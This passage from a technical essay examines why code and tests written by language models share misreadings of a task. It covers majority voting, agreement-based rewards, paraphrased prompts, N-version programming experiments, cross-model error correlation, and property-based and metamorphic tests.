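Suppose again that seven of eight programs and seven of eight tests treat "at most n" as "below n". The wrong group scores 7 × √7, or about 18.5, and the correct program scores 1. If five programs but only three tests contain the misreading, the wrong group scores 3 × √5, or about 6.7, and the correct group scores 5 × √3, or about 8.7. So the method can select the correct reading even when most of the programs are wrong, but only if most of the tests are correct.

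Taherkhani and colleagues also choose tests by vote. The model writes a test's input without an expected result, completes the test several times, and keeps the most common completion. After choosing the best program by the score above, they discard every test that it fails. In experiments with three models on two benchmarks, the reference solution passed 35 to 70 percent of tests that the model wrote in one step, 51 to 77 percent of those chosen by vote, and 84 to 91 percent of those left after the discarding step. That step removed only 4 to 11 percent of the valid tests.

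The remaining 9 to 16 percent pass on the chosen program but fail on the reference solution, so the program and the test depart from the reference in the same way. Filtering by agreement removes only errors on which the code and tests disagree, so these shared errors remain. Some of them may be reasonable answers to an unclear description. The researchers sorted 100 invalid tests by cause and attributed 12 to unclear descriptions, 27 to misunderstanding the function's logic or edge cases, and 28 to expecting unrequested behavior.

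Simple arithmetic shows when voting can correct a misreading. Suppose that a task has two possible readings and that each of nine samples independently contains the wrong one with probability p. The misreading wins the vote with probability

P(at least 5 of 9) = Σ C(9, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 5 to 9

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of nine. A misreading held on 40 percent of samples wins 27 percent of votes, and one held on 60 percent wins 73 percent. With 99 samples, the figures are about 2 and 98 percent.

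Voting can therefore make a model less independent of itself. Suppose Eckhardt and Lee's two coins represent two equally common kinds of task, one misread 40 percent of the time and the other 60 percent. If coder and tester each give one answer, both misread the same task 26 percent of the time. If each takes a nine-sample vote, each still misreads half of the tasks overall, but both misread the same task 30 percent of the time, and the correlation φ rises from 0.04 to 0.22. More samples would push φ toward 1. Voting still helps when most misreadings appear in only a minority of samples, because the error rate then falls by more than enough to offset the stronger correlation.

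### Agreement as a reward

A training loop can reward programs directly for agreeing with one another, without using expected values. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* with two Qwen3 models, of four and eight billion parameters. For each problem, the model generates ten inputs and writes 16 programs, which the system runs on those inputs and on any examples in the problem statement. A program's score is the share of inputs on which its output matches the most common one, so the oracle is the majority of the coder's own samples.

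Low agreement with the majority was a good sign that a program was wrong. More than 91 percent of the programs that agreed with the majority on at most half of the inputs failed the hidden tests. High agreement was much weaker evidence that a program was right. Among programs that matched the majority on every input, 44 percent of the smaller model's and 52 percent of the larger model's were still wrong. Those rates are lower than the models' overall failure rate of about 74 percent, but they are high enough to make agreement a poor basis for a reward.

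When Xu and colleagues trained the smaller model on the agreement score, the share of problems it solved on a single attempt rose from 26.0 to 27.8 percent, but the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 34.4 to 30.9 percent. The larger model showed the same pattern. Training had apparently reinforced whatever most samples already did, and correct minority answers became rarer. Xu and colleagues don't separate misreadings from other errors. Contest problems probably produce more faulty algorithms than misreadings, but a misreading shared by most samples would be rewarded in the same way.

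The researchers got much better results by using agreement only to discourage low-scoring programs. They ignored the higher-scoring half of each group, trained on the rest, and added a penalty that kept the model's output from becoming too random. The smaller model then solved 36.7 percent of problems on one attempt and 46.3 percent within 16 attempts. This was far more effective than using CodeT-style selection to choose among the untrained model's finished programs, which got only 29.1 percent of problems right with 32 samples, although at least one sample was correct on 35.9 percent.

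Ignoring the top half doesn't protect a correct reading that few samples share. If seven programs misread the task and one is correct, the correct one has the least agreement on any input that separates the readings. It therefore stays in the half used for training and receives the penalty of −2.65 from the earlier example. The method works because low-agreement programs are usually wrong, but it fails on tasks where they are right.

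### Rewording the task

Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing*, checked generated programs using an idea from the testing of mathematical software. A tester who doesn't know the sine of x can still check that a sine program gives the same answer for x and π − x. Likewise, if two prompts mean the same thing, the programs that a model writes for them should behave the same way.

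GPT-4 wrote a program for each of 164 short Python tasks, then paraphrased each task description five times and wrote a program for each paraphrase. A standard tool generated 20 inputs per task. The method flagged the original program as wrong if more than half of the paraphrase programs gave a different output from it on at least one input. It flagged 18 of the 24 incorrect original programs and 12 of the 140 correct ones. The experiment involved no training.

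Much of that success came from repeating the request, whether or not it was reworded. When the researchers ran the original prompt five times, they caught 14 wrong programs and raised ten false alarms. Rewording the prompt caught four more wrong programs and raised two more false alarms, but with only 24 wrong programs to catch, the difference could be due to luck. Reporting an error whenever any program from a reworded prompt disagreed caught another two wrong programs but raised the number of false alarms from 12 to 31.

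One of the failed tasks was to count the n-digit numbers that begin or end with 1. The paraphrases changed little except to replace "total quantity" with "total amount" or "total number", and all of the programs made the same mistake. Another task was to remove "all elements that occur more than once", which turns 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 into 1, 3, 4. GPT-4 paraphrased this as eliminating "duplicate integers", which most programmers would take to mean keeping one copy of each number, giving 1, 2, 3, 4. The programs written from the paraphrases followed the new wording and outvoted a correct program. The rewording caused this shared misreading, much as the model-written descriptions of Java code passed bugs on to the tester.

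Rewording the prompt is most likely to help when a particular phrase causes the error. A model that misreads "at most 5" may do better with "5 or less". Rewording is less likely to help when the model mistakes the whole task for a familiar one, because a faithful paraphrase describes the same task and can cause the same confusion. Having the model explain the problem before solving it has a similar limitation. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's own written analysis did not significantly improve its programs, whereas a correct human-written analysis improved them a great deal. In Kohli's classification experiment, rewording the prompt barely changed the number of effective votes.

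### Unstable and stable misreadings

Resampling the model or rewording the prompt can expose a misreading only if the model sometimes reads the task correctly. Both work best on misreadings that appear in a minority of samples or depend on one phrase. Hiding the code makes the model read the task afresh when it writes the tests, but it will usually repeat a misreading that is stable across samples and wordings. Voting among samples then makes the mistake almost certain, and rewarding agreement between the code and tests reinforces it.

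Comparing samples may be more useful for flagging tasks the model might have misread than for choosing a reading by majority vote. In the earlier illustration, the model misreads 10 percent of tasks nine times out of ten and the rest one time in a hundred. Suppose a developer draws nine programs for every task and drops the task from training unless all nine agree. This removes 14 percent of the tasks. On the remaining tasks, the agreed reading is wrong 4.5 percent of the time, compared with 9.9 percent for a single sample and 10 percent for a majority vote over all the tasks. However, more than half of the dropped tasks are ones the model nearly always reads correctly. In practice, more such tasks would be dropped, because ordinary bugs also make programs disagree. The check also needs an input on which the two readings give different outputs.

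Even this check fails to catch a misreading that appears in every sample. If one of Sharifloo and colleagues' six models misreads the nested-bracket task every time, its nine programs will agree and the task will stay in the training set.

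## How much independence does a different model bring?

If a different model writes the tests, it may misread different tasks than the coder does. The covariance between the two error rates in Littlewood and Miller's formula would then shrink, and so would the rate of joint misreading. Most of the evidence on how much they shrink comes from experiments that compared programs with other programs and are much older than language models.

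### Twenty-seven programs for one missile system

N-version programming means running separately written versions of a program and voting on their outputs. By the 1980s, two separately written programs controlled the Airbus A310's slats and flaps. Some engineers also wanted to use a second version as an easy test oracle, by running both versions on many inputs and treating matching outputs as correct. Accepting a program during training because it passes another model's tests relies on the same assumption, that two separate authors will rarely make the same mistake.

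*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs for each input with those of a carefully tested reference program.

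Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9 percent of inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. One Virginia version and one California version failed together 325 times, when about two joint failures would be expected.

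Roughly half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program, and the shared faults they had analyzed occurred at both universities. For example, four versions compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program had to use. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures per version, but two or more versions failed because of it on the same input only eight times. Counting how often versions fail together can therefore miss a mistake that several authors share.

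Knight and Leveson thought the programs might share errors because some parts of the problem were harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. They didn't blame the specification, which an earlier project had already debugged. They also suggested that compilers and tests catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. Filtering programs by agreement with tests in a training loop has a similar effect, because the errors that survive are the ones the code and tests share. The result was contentious, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some supporters of N-version programming of misdescribing their work.

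### The same program, written by coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to coding agents instead of students. They used 69 combinations of five agent systems (including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex), 23 models and three programming languages. Each combination attempted one program, and 48 produced programs that passed 200 random tests. Of the other 21 combinations, most produced no usable program, and only four produced programs that gave wrong answers.

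On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 versions never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected under independence. This ratio of 3.7 understates how alike the versions were, because the worst version accounts for about three quarters of the expected joint failures. Among the Rust programs alone, Ron and colleagues counted 419 joint failures, compared with about five expected.

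Using a different agent system helped only a little. When both versions in a pair failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65 percent of pairs built with the same agent system and 55 percent of pairs built with different systems. Changing the programming language made no obvious difference.

Most of these failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right method is to find the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many of the agents computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5 and the circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 8, a program that uses the circumcircle wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

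Ron and colleagues attribute such clusters to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Ambiguity does explain a smaller cluster, in which versions written by Gemini 3.1 Pro compared angles in a way the specification arguably allows. But it seems a poor explanation for the circle mistake, because whether three points fit inside a circle has only one answer. The agents more likely defaulted to a familiar formula, much as the models in Sharifloo and colleagues' study mistook the nested-bracket task for the usual bracket exercise.

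Voting still reduced failures on average. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three versions and took each group's majority output. The mean number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group, and 68 percent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 percent of single versions.

The published totals also show which failures the vote removed. They are exactly consistent with 18 of the 48 versions failing on the same 419 inputs. In that case, 5,406 of the possible groups contain at least two of those 18 versions and get all 419 inputs wrong, which gives the average of 131 failures per group. Voting therefore removed only about a sixth of the failures on these inputs, which had averaged 157 per version. It removed nearly all of the other 230 failures per version, most of which came from the one very bad program. If the versions had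 failed independently, the average group would have failed about 0.3 times per million inputs.

The shared mistake is what matters for training, and whether a second author helped with it depended on who that author was. None of the 11 Codex versions that passed the initial tests had any failures, so a tester that understood the task as they did would have known the right answers. But it would also have needed an input that exposed the mistake, and only about one random input in 2,400 did. A program with the circle mistake therefore had a 92 percent chance of passing 200 random tests, even when every expected value was correct.

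The experiment used one specification and produced only one program per combination, so it gives little evidence of how much of the agreement would recur if the same model tried again.

### Twelve models on contest problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered many more tasks. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages and with three styles of prompt, five times for each combination. The researchers had removed problems that were too easy or too hard for most models, and they discarded every solution that failed three basic tests. The expected outputs for the remaining tests came from human-written reference solutions.

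To measure what voting gained, Nogueira and colleagues define *redundancy effectiveness*. A program or group counts as correct on a problem only if it passes every test, and its reliability is the share of problems on which it does so. Then

effectiveness = (R_vote − R_single) / (R_independent − R_single)

where R_single is the average reliability of the group's members on their own, R_vote is the group's reliability under majority voting, and R_independent is what voting would achieve if the members kept their individual failure rates but failed on unrelated tests. A value of 1 means that voting gained as much as independence would allow, and 0 means that it gained nothing.

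Across all groups of five programs, reliability was 0.91, compared with 0.88 for a single program. It would have been about 0.95 if the programs had failed independently. Effectiveness was 0.44 overall, and the table gives it separately for groups that share one feature and groups that vary it.

| Group of programs | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| At least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
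| Same programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| At least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same prompting style | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| At least two prompting styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Mixing models made by far the most difference. Adding more versions from the same model did not improve effectiveness, and prompting style hardly mattered, even though one style explicitly asked for an unconventional solution. The results for mixed groups may understate the benefit of diversity, because a group of five counts as mixed even if four of its programs come from the same model.

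The benefit depended heavily on the pair. Programs by GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least similar failures, and groups of five drawn from those two models reached an effectiveness of 0.69. One pair of weak models, Ministral 3 and a small Qwen coder, had a negative effectiveness, meaning the vote did worse than its members' average. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, scored 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 that GPT-OSS achieved alone, so a developer who already knows which model is best may gain nothing by combining it with another.

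Failures were more alike on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. Nogueira and colleagues measured similarity as the number of standard deviations by which shared failures exceeded their expected count. This score averaged 2.0 on ordinary inputs and 3.4 on edge cases. Part of the difference arises because the score grows with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge-case tests. But the advantage of using a different model was also larger on edge cases.

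The researchers then read about 650 of the faulty programs and found that, as with the students' cosines, different failures could have the same cause. On one problem, about how values connect on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most relied on overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions and ignored how the values were arranged.

Many of the other shared faults were programs that ran too slowly or used too much memory. These are weak evidence of misreading, because a model that writes a slow program may still understand the task and attach the right expected value to a small input. Correlations between programs may therefore be a poor guide to how often a tester repeats the coder's mistake, and estimates based on them could be too high or too low.

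### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models, though not on code. It used their answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and their ratings of how well résumés fitted job descriptions. When two models on the smaller leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the larger leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

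When two models both got a question wrong, more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer, even when they came from different companies. According to a regression on the smaller leaderboard, two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same answer to about 60 percent of the questions both got wrong, rising to about 74 percent if each model were one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points on that leaderboard but 7 on the larger one, where sharing a base architecture added 8. Models with different names may also be the same model. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to more than 99.8 percent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no stated connection between them.

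Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which stronger models' failures were less like those of other models. The two results may be compatible because the studies measured different things. On contest problems, weak models shared simple faults that strong ones avoided. For example, four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that exceeded the time limit on one problem, and the strongest models wrote none. Kim and colleagues instead checked whether two models gave the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. The few questions that two good models both get wrong probably have an especially plausible wrong answer or a mistake in the official answer.

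Matching wrong answers are a closer proxy for shared misreadings, because a program usually fails tests that misread the task differently. Better models may therefore share fewer misreadings overall, but those may be a larger fraction of the misreadings that remain. If a developer upgrades both models, training would then reward fewer wrong programs, but using different models would provide less protection.

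Kim and colleagues also used some models' answers to grade other models, much as a tester's expected values are used to grade code. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared wrong answers as right. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers wrong when their own answers were wrong. A tester would likewise underrate a coder that became more accurate than it during training.

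### Testing another model's repairs

Few experiments vary who writes the tests while keeping the programs fixed. Chen and colleagues did this for programs repaired after software updates. In their main experiments, a model read the release note for a change in Python, Node.js or SQLite and repaired an old program by choosing from a menu of code fragments. It also wrote up to three test inputs before starting the repair. The expected outputs came from running the old program on the old version of the software.

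Adding a model's own test inputs to a typical input reduced false acceptances for all four models, but none of the reductions was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Out of 456 attempts per model, false acceptances fell from 22 to 9 for GPT-5.6-luna (a low-cost OpenAI model), from 98 to 80 for Qwen3-8B, from 71 to 47 for gpt-oss-20b and from 49 to 30 for Qwen3.6-35B. A single input that the researchers wrote from the release note did much better for the three weaker models, leaving 24 false acceptances for Qwen3-8B, 8 for gpt-oss-20b and 7 for Qwen3.6-35B.

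The weaker models' own tests accepted about a third of their wrong repairs, whereas tests by GPT-5.6-luna accepted 5 to 17 percent. Some of this gap may reflect missing tests rather than a lack of independence, because wrong repairs can't be caught on tasks with no valid tests. Qwen3-8B wrote at least one valid test for only 30 of 73 tasks, compared with 71 for GPT-5.6-luna.

Chen and colleagues therefore compared the models on the 21 tasks for which all four had written valid tests. The table gives the share of wrong repairs that the tests accepted.

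| Tests written by | GPT-5.6-luna's repairs | Qwen3-8B's repairs | gpt-oss-20b's repairs | Qwen3.6-35B's repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0% | 15.7% | 12.5% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.0% | 14.3% | 17.9% | 10.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.0% | 25.7% | 26.8% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 40.0% | 15.7% | 21.4% | 23.4% |

Tests accepted 16.1 percent of wrong repairs on average when the same model wrote the tests and the repair, and 18.7 percent when different models did, so independence seemed to bring no benefit. The choice of test writer mattered more. GPT-5.6-luna's tests accepted about 8 percent of wrong repairs on average, while the other models' tests accepted 19 to 25 percent. In a separate run with the same prompt, GPT-5.6-luna's tests accepted none of three models' wrong repairs and 2.9 percent of Qwen3-8B's. Chen and colleagues therefore credit the test writer's capability more than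 its independence. They present this as a hypothesis because they thought of the comparison only after seeing the results.

The table supports a weaker conclusion than the two averages suggest. GPT-5.6-luna's tests accepted none of its own wrong repairs, which pulls down the same-model average. Among the other three models, tests accepted 21.5 percent of the writer's own wrong repairs and 15.6 percent of the others', as one would expect if independence helped. For gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.6-35B, no writer's tests were worse than the model's own. Chance also has a large effect. Tests from two runs of GPT-5.6-luna accepted 15.7 and 2.9 percent of the same wrong repairs, so a difference of 2.6 points between the averages means very little.

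The old program supplies the expected outputs, so the comparison also covers only finding distinguishing inputs, and capability may well matter most for that.

In a further experiment, three of the models wrote whole programs and stated the expected outputs of their own tests. GPT-5.6-luna made few mistakes, but 15 of its 23 wrong programs passed both the typical input and its own tests. So did 9 of gpt-oss-20b's 43 wrong programs and 10 of Qwen3.6-35B's 65. The strongest model's own tests were therefore the least likely to expose its errors. The model could have misread the task the same way in the program and the tests. But each model wrote both in a single answer, so it could also have copied the program's behavior into the expected values.

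False alarms showed the opposite pattern. GPT-5.6-luna's tests rejected 13 percent of its own correct programs, compared with 49 percent for Qwen3.6-35B and 65 percent for gpt-oss-20b. Nobody here ran one model's tests on another model's programs. But a test with a wrong expected value would reject correct code no matter which model wrote it, so tests from either of the other two models would probably have rejected much of GPT-5.6-luna's correct code.

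### Critics from two providers

*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) compared test writers from the same provider with test writers from different providers, using hypotheses and methods fixed in advance. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a first set of tests for existing Python modules. A tool then made mutants of each module, and a critic saw the mutants those tests missed and wrote more tests to catch them. The critic was either Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6-terra, an OpenAI model with a similar price per token.

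In the first experiment, the outside critic caught five mutants that the Claude critic missed, and missed none that the Claude critic caught. The difference was not significant (p = 0.06), though there was little room for a larger one because both critics caught nearly everything on three of the four modules. An early analysis had given the outside critic a much larger advantage (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁵) because a limit of 16,000 output tokens cut off the Claude critic's longer answers, and the software recorded those answers as catching no mutants. Otterson fixed this and reran the affected cases to get the corrected result.

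In that experiment, the two critics had also started from different tests. The second experiment gave both critics the same starting tests, in 20 trials across four modules. On average, the Claude critic caught 78 percent of the mutants that the starting tests had missed, and the outside critic caught 17.8 percentage points more (95 percent interval, 3.9 to 34.7). One trial accounted for 39 of the 66 additional mutants caught. In that trial, the Claude critic broke the required format once and then hit the output limit again, by then 32,000 tokens. Without that trial, the gap was 12.9 points.

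On one module the outside critic had a more convincing advantage. The Claude critic caught five of ten missed mutants in all five trials, while the outside critic caught all ten in four trials and seven in the fifth. This could mean that a second model notices things the first overlooks, or that GPT-5.6-terra was better at this kind of numerical code. With only one tester and two critics, the experiment can't separate those explanations. It would help to have GPT-5.6-terra write the first tests and then try each model as critic.

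Neither result bears on expected values that come from misreading the task. Otterson kept a test only if the existing module passed it, so the module was the oracle. If the module was based on a misreading of the task, the procedure would have discarded any test that caught the error.

The same gap remains in the one study here that trained the models. Wang and colleagues found that coders trained against a separate tester did better than coders trained in a loop where one model played both roles, at all three model sizes tested. But the coder and tester started from the same checkpoint, so they initially tended to interpret problems the same way, and a trusted solution corrected the tester's wrong answers. The improvement came from some combination of opposed incentives and tests aimed at the specific code the tester was shown. The experiment could not show whether a tester with different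 prior training would have corrected misreadings.

### When a weaker outsider costs more than it adds

Model diversity helps on average. Groups from several models achieved 0.44 of the possible gain from voting, compared with about 0.25 for groups from one model, and Otterson's outside critic caught more mutants. In Cuadron and Gupta's review experiment, three GPT models accepted far fewer of other models' wrong programs than of their own. But they also rejected other models' correct programs much more often, which also harms training.

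How much a different model helps as the tester depends on the coder's other answers to the same task. Suppose a weak outside tester reads "at most 5" as "below 5", and all eight of the coder's programs are correct. Under the all-or-nothing reward, all eight fail and receive the same reward, so the coder learns nothing from the task. This wastes computing time but does no other harm. If seven programs are correct and one shares the tester's misreading, only the wrong program earns the reward. After normalization it gets +2.65 and each correct program gets −0.38, which trains the coder toward a misreading it had mostly avoided.

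A same-model tester would have been safer on that task, since a model that usually reads the phrase correctly as a coder will probably do so as a tester too. The outside tester is more useful on tasks that the coder usually misreads, provided that it reads them correctly. Using a second model therefore helps if it is about as accurate as the first and tends to misread different tasks. It hurts if the second model is much weaker, because its own misreadings then outnumber those it exposes. The experiments don't establish how much weaker the second model can be before it does more harm than good, and the answer would depend on the tasks.

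Provider names are a weak guide to which model pairs will work. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, results varied much more from pair to pair than they did on average between same-model and mixed groups. A developer could run candidate models on a few hundred tasks with trusted answers, then choose a tester that is accurate overall and does well on the tasks the coder gets wrong. The developer should grade the tester on the expected values it writes, since its skill at writing programs is only indirect evidence that those values will be correct.

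Cost is less of an obstacle than it was in the 1980s, when every extra version required another team. In Otterson's second experiment, the outside critic even cost less, about $2 compared with $11, mostly because it wrote much shorter answers. Running a second model's tests is also no harder than running the first's. The bigger problem is likely to be correct programs that earn no reward.

### What different models still share

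Developers train their models on overlapping collections of public text and code, and some models are derived from others. A standard exercise that appears thousands of times in that material can lead unrelated models to make the same mistake. The circumcircle formula and the balanced-bracket exercise may be examples. The effects of company and architecture that Kim and colleagues measured are consistent with this explanation, though none of these studies traced a shared error to particular training data.

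Common training data can't be the only cause of shared errors, because the students in Virginia and California had varied educations and still made the same mistakes. When Knight and Leveson asked them which parts of the problem were hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar. In some tasks, almost any author is likely to make a particular error. Training a model on different data would probably remove some shared errors and leave others.

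The coder and tester read the same task description, however different the models are. If it doesn't specify whether "between 3 and 5" includes the endpoints, two otherwise unrelated models may both assume the more common convention, so their agreement isn't evidence of what the customer wanted. A misleading sentence can also cause both models to make mistakes, as He and colleagues found when they inserted one for the coder and the tester.

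Designers of N-version systems saw this problem early and tried giving teams separate specifications. Knight and Leveson describe one project in which two specifications were written independently in a formal language and then checked against each other, which exposed faults before anyone wrote the programs. In another, one person wrote all the specifications in three different languages, and Knight and Leveson call the resulting independence "syntactic only". The same limitation applies when a single model paraphrases a task for two testers, because both receive that model's interpretation of the task.

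## Do property-based and metamorphic tests avoid the misreading?

An ordinary test specifies the expected output for one input, and a model that has misread the task will get that output wrong. Property-based and metamorphic tests need only a rule that every correct program must satisfy, and the model may get the rule right even when it would get the exact output wrong. But the rule still comes from someone's reading of the task, so these tests help only when the misreading doesn't affect the rule.

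### Rules in place of expected outputs

A property-based test consists of a rule, called the property, a generator that produces inputs, and a checker that decides whether the program's output obeys the rule. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, express what such a test tries to establish as

for every input x: if x is valid, then P(x, f(x)) is true

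where f is the program and P is the property. There are usually too many inputs to try them all, so the generator draws a sample, often of 100.

*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a faulty sorting program that picks one element, sorts the smaller and larger elements separately, and loses any others equal to the one it picked. The test generates random lists and checks that the output is in order and has the same elements as the input, counting repeats. A list with a repeated number fails the second check, but the program would pass if the test checked only the order. When a list fails, the testing library shrinks it by removing elements and simplifying numbers for as long as the test still fails. It might end with the list 0, 0, for which the program returns a single 0. A programmer can diagnose that much faster than a failure on 40 random numbers.

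A metamorphic relation is a rule about how a program's outputs on related inputs must compare. For example, a sine program must give the same answer for x and π − x. To check the rule, the tester runs the program on one input, changes that input in a chosen way, runs the program again and compares the outputs. Wang and Zhu adapted this idea to prompts. *Gimitest* (2026) notes that such relations are necessary but not sufficient for correctness. A program that violates one is wrong, but a sine program that always returns 0 satisfies the relation above.

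Rules can help because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. To test a program that splits a number into primes, a checker can multiply the primes and compare the product with the original, which takes much less skill than writing the program. One rule also covers any number of inputs, whereas a tester that writes 15 expected values has to get all 15 right.

### "At most n" under five relations

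If the task is to count the prices that are at most n, the correct program returns 3 for the list 3, 5, 5, 8 and n = 5. A program based on misreading "at most" as "below" returns 1. The table shows which of several relations each program satisfies.

| Relation | Correct program | Misread program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the list leaves the count unchanged | 3, then 3 | 1, then 1 | Both pass |
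| Raising n to 6 never lowers the count | 3, then 3 | 1, then 3 | Both pass |
| "At most 5" plus "more than 5" equals the list's length | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Misread program fails |
| The same, but the checker counts 5 as "more than 5" | 3 + 3 = 6 | 1 + 3 = 4 | Correct program fails |
| Adding a price of 5 raises the count by one | 3, then 4 | 1, then 1 | Misread program fails |

Tests that reorder the list or raise n cannot expose the misreading, however many inputs the generator tries, because both readings satisfy those relations. Adding the program's count to the count of prices above 5 does expose it, because the misread program also leaves out both 5s and the total is 2 instead of 4.

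This works only if the checker's author reads "more than" correctly. A tester that takes "at most 5" to mean "below 5" could easily put every other price, including the 5s, in the "more than 5" group. The misread program then passes and the correct one fails, as with a wrong expected value. Adding a price of 5 gives a reliable check, but writing it requires knowing that a price of 5 counts, and a tester that knows this could just as well have written the expected value of 3.

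So a relation helps only if the two readings disagree about it and its author does not repeat the coder's error. If d is the chance that a tester's rules include one that separates the readings, and s is the chance that the tester repeats the coder's misreading in that rule, the tests catch the misreading with probability

d × (1 − s)

In the earlier illustration, a tester repeats the coder's misreading 82 percent of the time, so expected values on distinguishing inputs catch 18 percent of misreadings. Suppose that a tester who writes rules instead of expected values repeats the misreading only 41 percent of the time. If half of the rule sets separate the two readings, they catch 30 percent of misreadings. If only a quarter do, they catch 15 percent, which is less than the expected values catch.

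The generator also has to produce a distinguishing input, here a list that contains n. If it draws n and ten prices at random from 1 to 1,000, about 1 percent of lists contain n, and there is a 37 percent chance that none of 100 lists will. A generator that picks n from the list itself always produces a distinguishing input, but its author has to suspect that the boundary matters.

Relations that cannot distinguish the readings are still useful when a trusted answer is available, because they extend it to new inputs. If a person has established that the count for 3, 5, 5, 8 is 3, reordering the list gives more tests with the same answer. In an example from Akhond and Uddin's *LLM Assisted Coding with Metamorphic Specification Mutation Agent* (2025), this kind of transformation turned four trusted tests into 15 and raised code coverage from about 85 to 97 percent. Their system ran each new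 test on a reference solution and sent back or discarded the ones that failed.

### The Property-Generated Solver

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PGS*, argue that rules can break a "cycle of self-deception" in which a model's tests share the faults of its code. Their Property-Generated Solver repairs programs in a loop:

1. The coder writes a program from the task description.
2. The tester proposes five properties and turns them into checking code.
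3. The system tries each check on the public tests, which are the worked examples that come with the task, and discards any check that contradicts them.
4. The tester generates 64 inputs, and the system runs the program on them with the remaining checks inserted into its code.
5. If a check fails, the tester selects the shortest failing input and sends it to the coder along with the broken rule and the program's output.
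6. The coder revises the program, and the loop repeats up to five times.

The loop raised the share of contest problems solved from 64.4 to 76.5 percent when a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model filled both roles. It ran at inference and did not train the model for either role.

To test whether checking is easier than solving, He, Chen and colleagues gave the same model 100 of these problems. For each one, they recorded whether the model could write a correct program and whether it could write a valid property that distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones.

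| Problems | Correct program | Working property | Working property after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (32) | 90.6% | 93.8% | 96.9% |
| Medium (34) | 67.6% | 91.2% | 94.1% |
| Hard (34) | 32.4% | 76.5% | 88.2% |
| All (100) | 63% | 87% | 93% |

The large gap on hard problems supports the claim that a model can often check what it cannot solve. Independence, however, depends on how many of the 13 problems without a working property were also among the 37 that the model failed to solve, and the gap does not measure that overlap. If the failures were independent, about five problems would be in both groups. Hard problems account for most failures of both kinds, which alone raises the expected overlap to between six and seven. At worst, all 13 are in both groups, and the model could not check 35 percent of the problems it got wrong. The comparison is also between properties and whole programs,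 but the actual alternative to a property is an expected value for one small input, which a model can often work out without solving the general problem.

Properties did less well on another measurement from the same system. Before the system inserted any checks, 25.3 percent of programs ran but gave wrong answers. The checks exposed about half of these as explicit rule violations and left the rest, 12.6 percent of all programs, undetected. The share of programs that passed did not change, so the checks apparently raised few false alarms. A property can evidently distinguish some wrong solutions from right ones and still miss the mistake in a given program.

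The examples that He, Chen and colleagues describe suggest that properties catch coding slips more readily than misreadings of the task. In one, a program had to find the lowest cost of making every character in a string the same, and a check that the cost was finite exposed its bug. The cost must be finite under almost any reading of the task, so this check would miss most misreadings. In another, the checker compared a fast algorithm with a simple simulation that the model also wrote. Simple code is more likely to be free of bugs, but a model that has misread the task would simulate the wrong thing.

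Much of the protection against misreadings probably comes from the public tests, whose expected outputs the model did not write. When the researchers added the components one at a time, unfiltered properties raised the success rate by 1.3 points and the filter added another 3.1. The filter removes a misread property only if a public test includes an input for which the correct reading and the misreading give different results. A worked example with the list 3, 4, 8 and n = 5 would let through a rule that counts only prices below 5. The filter could not be used in a training loop without public tests.

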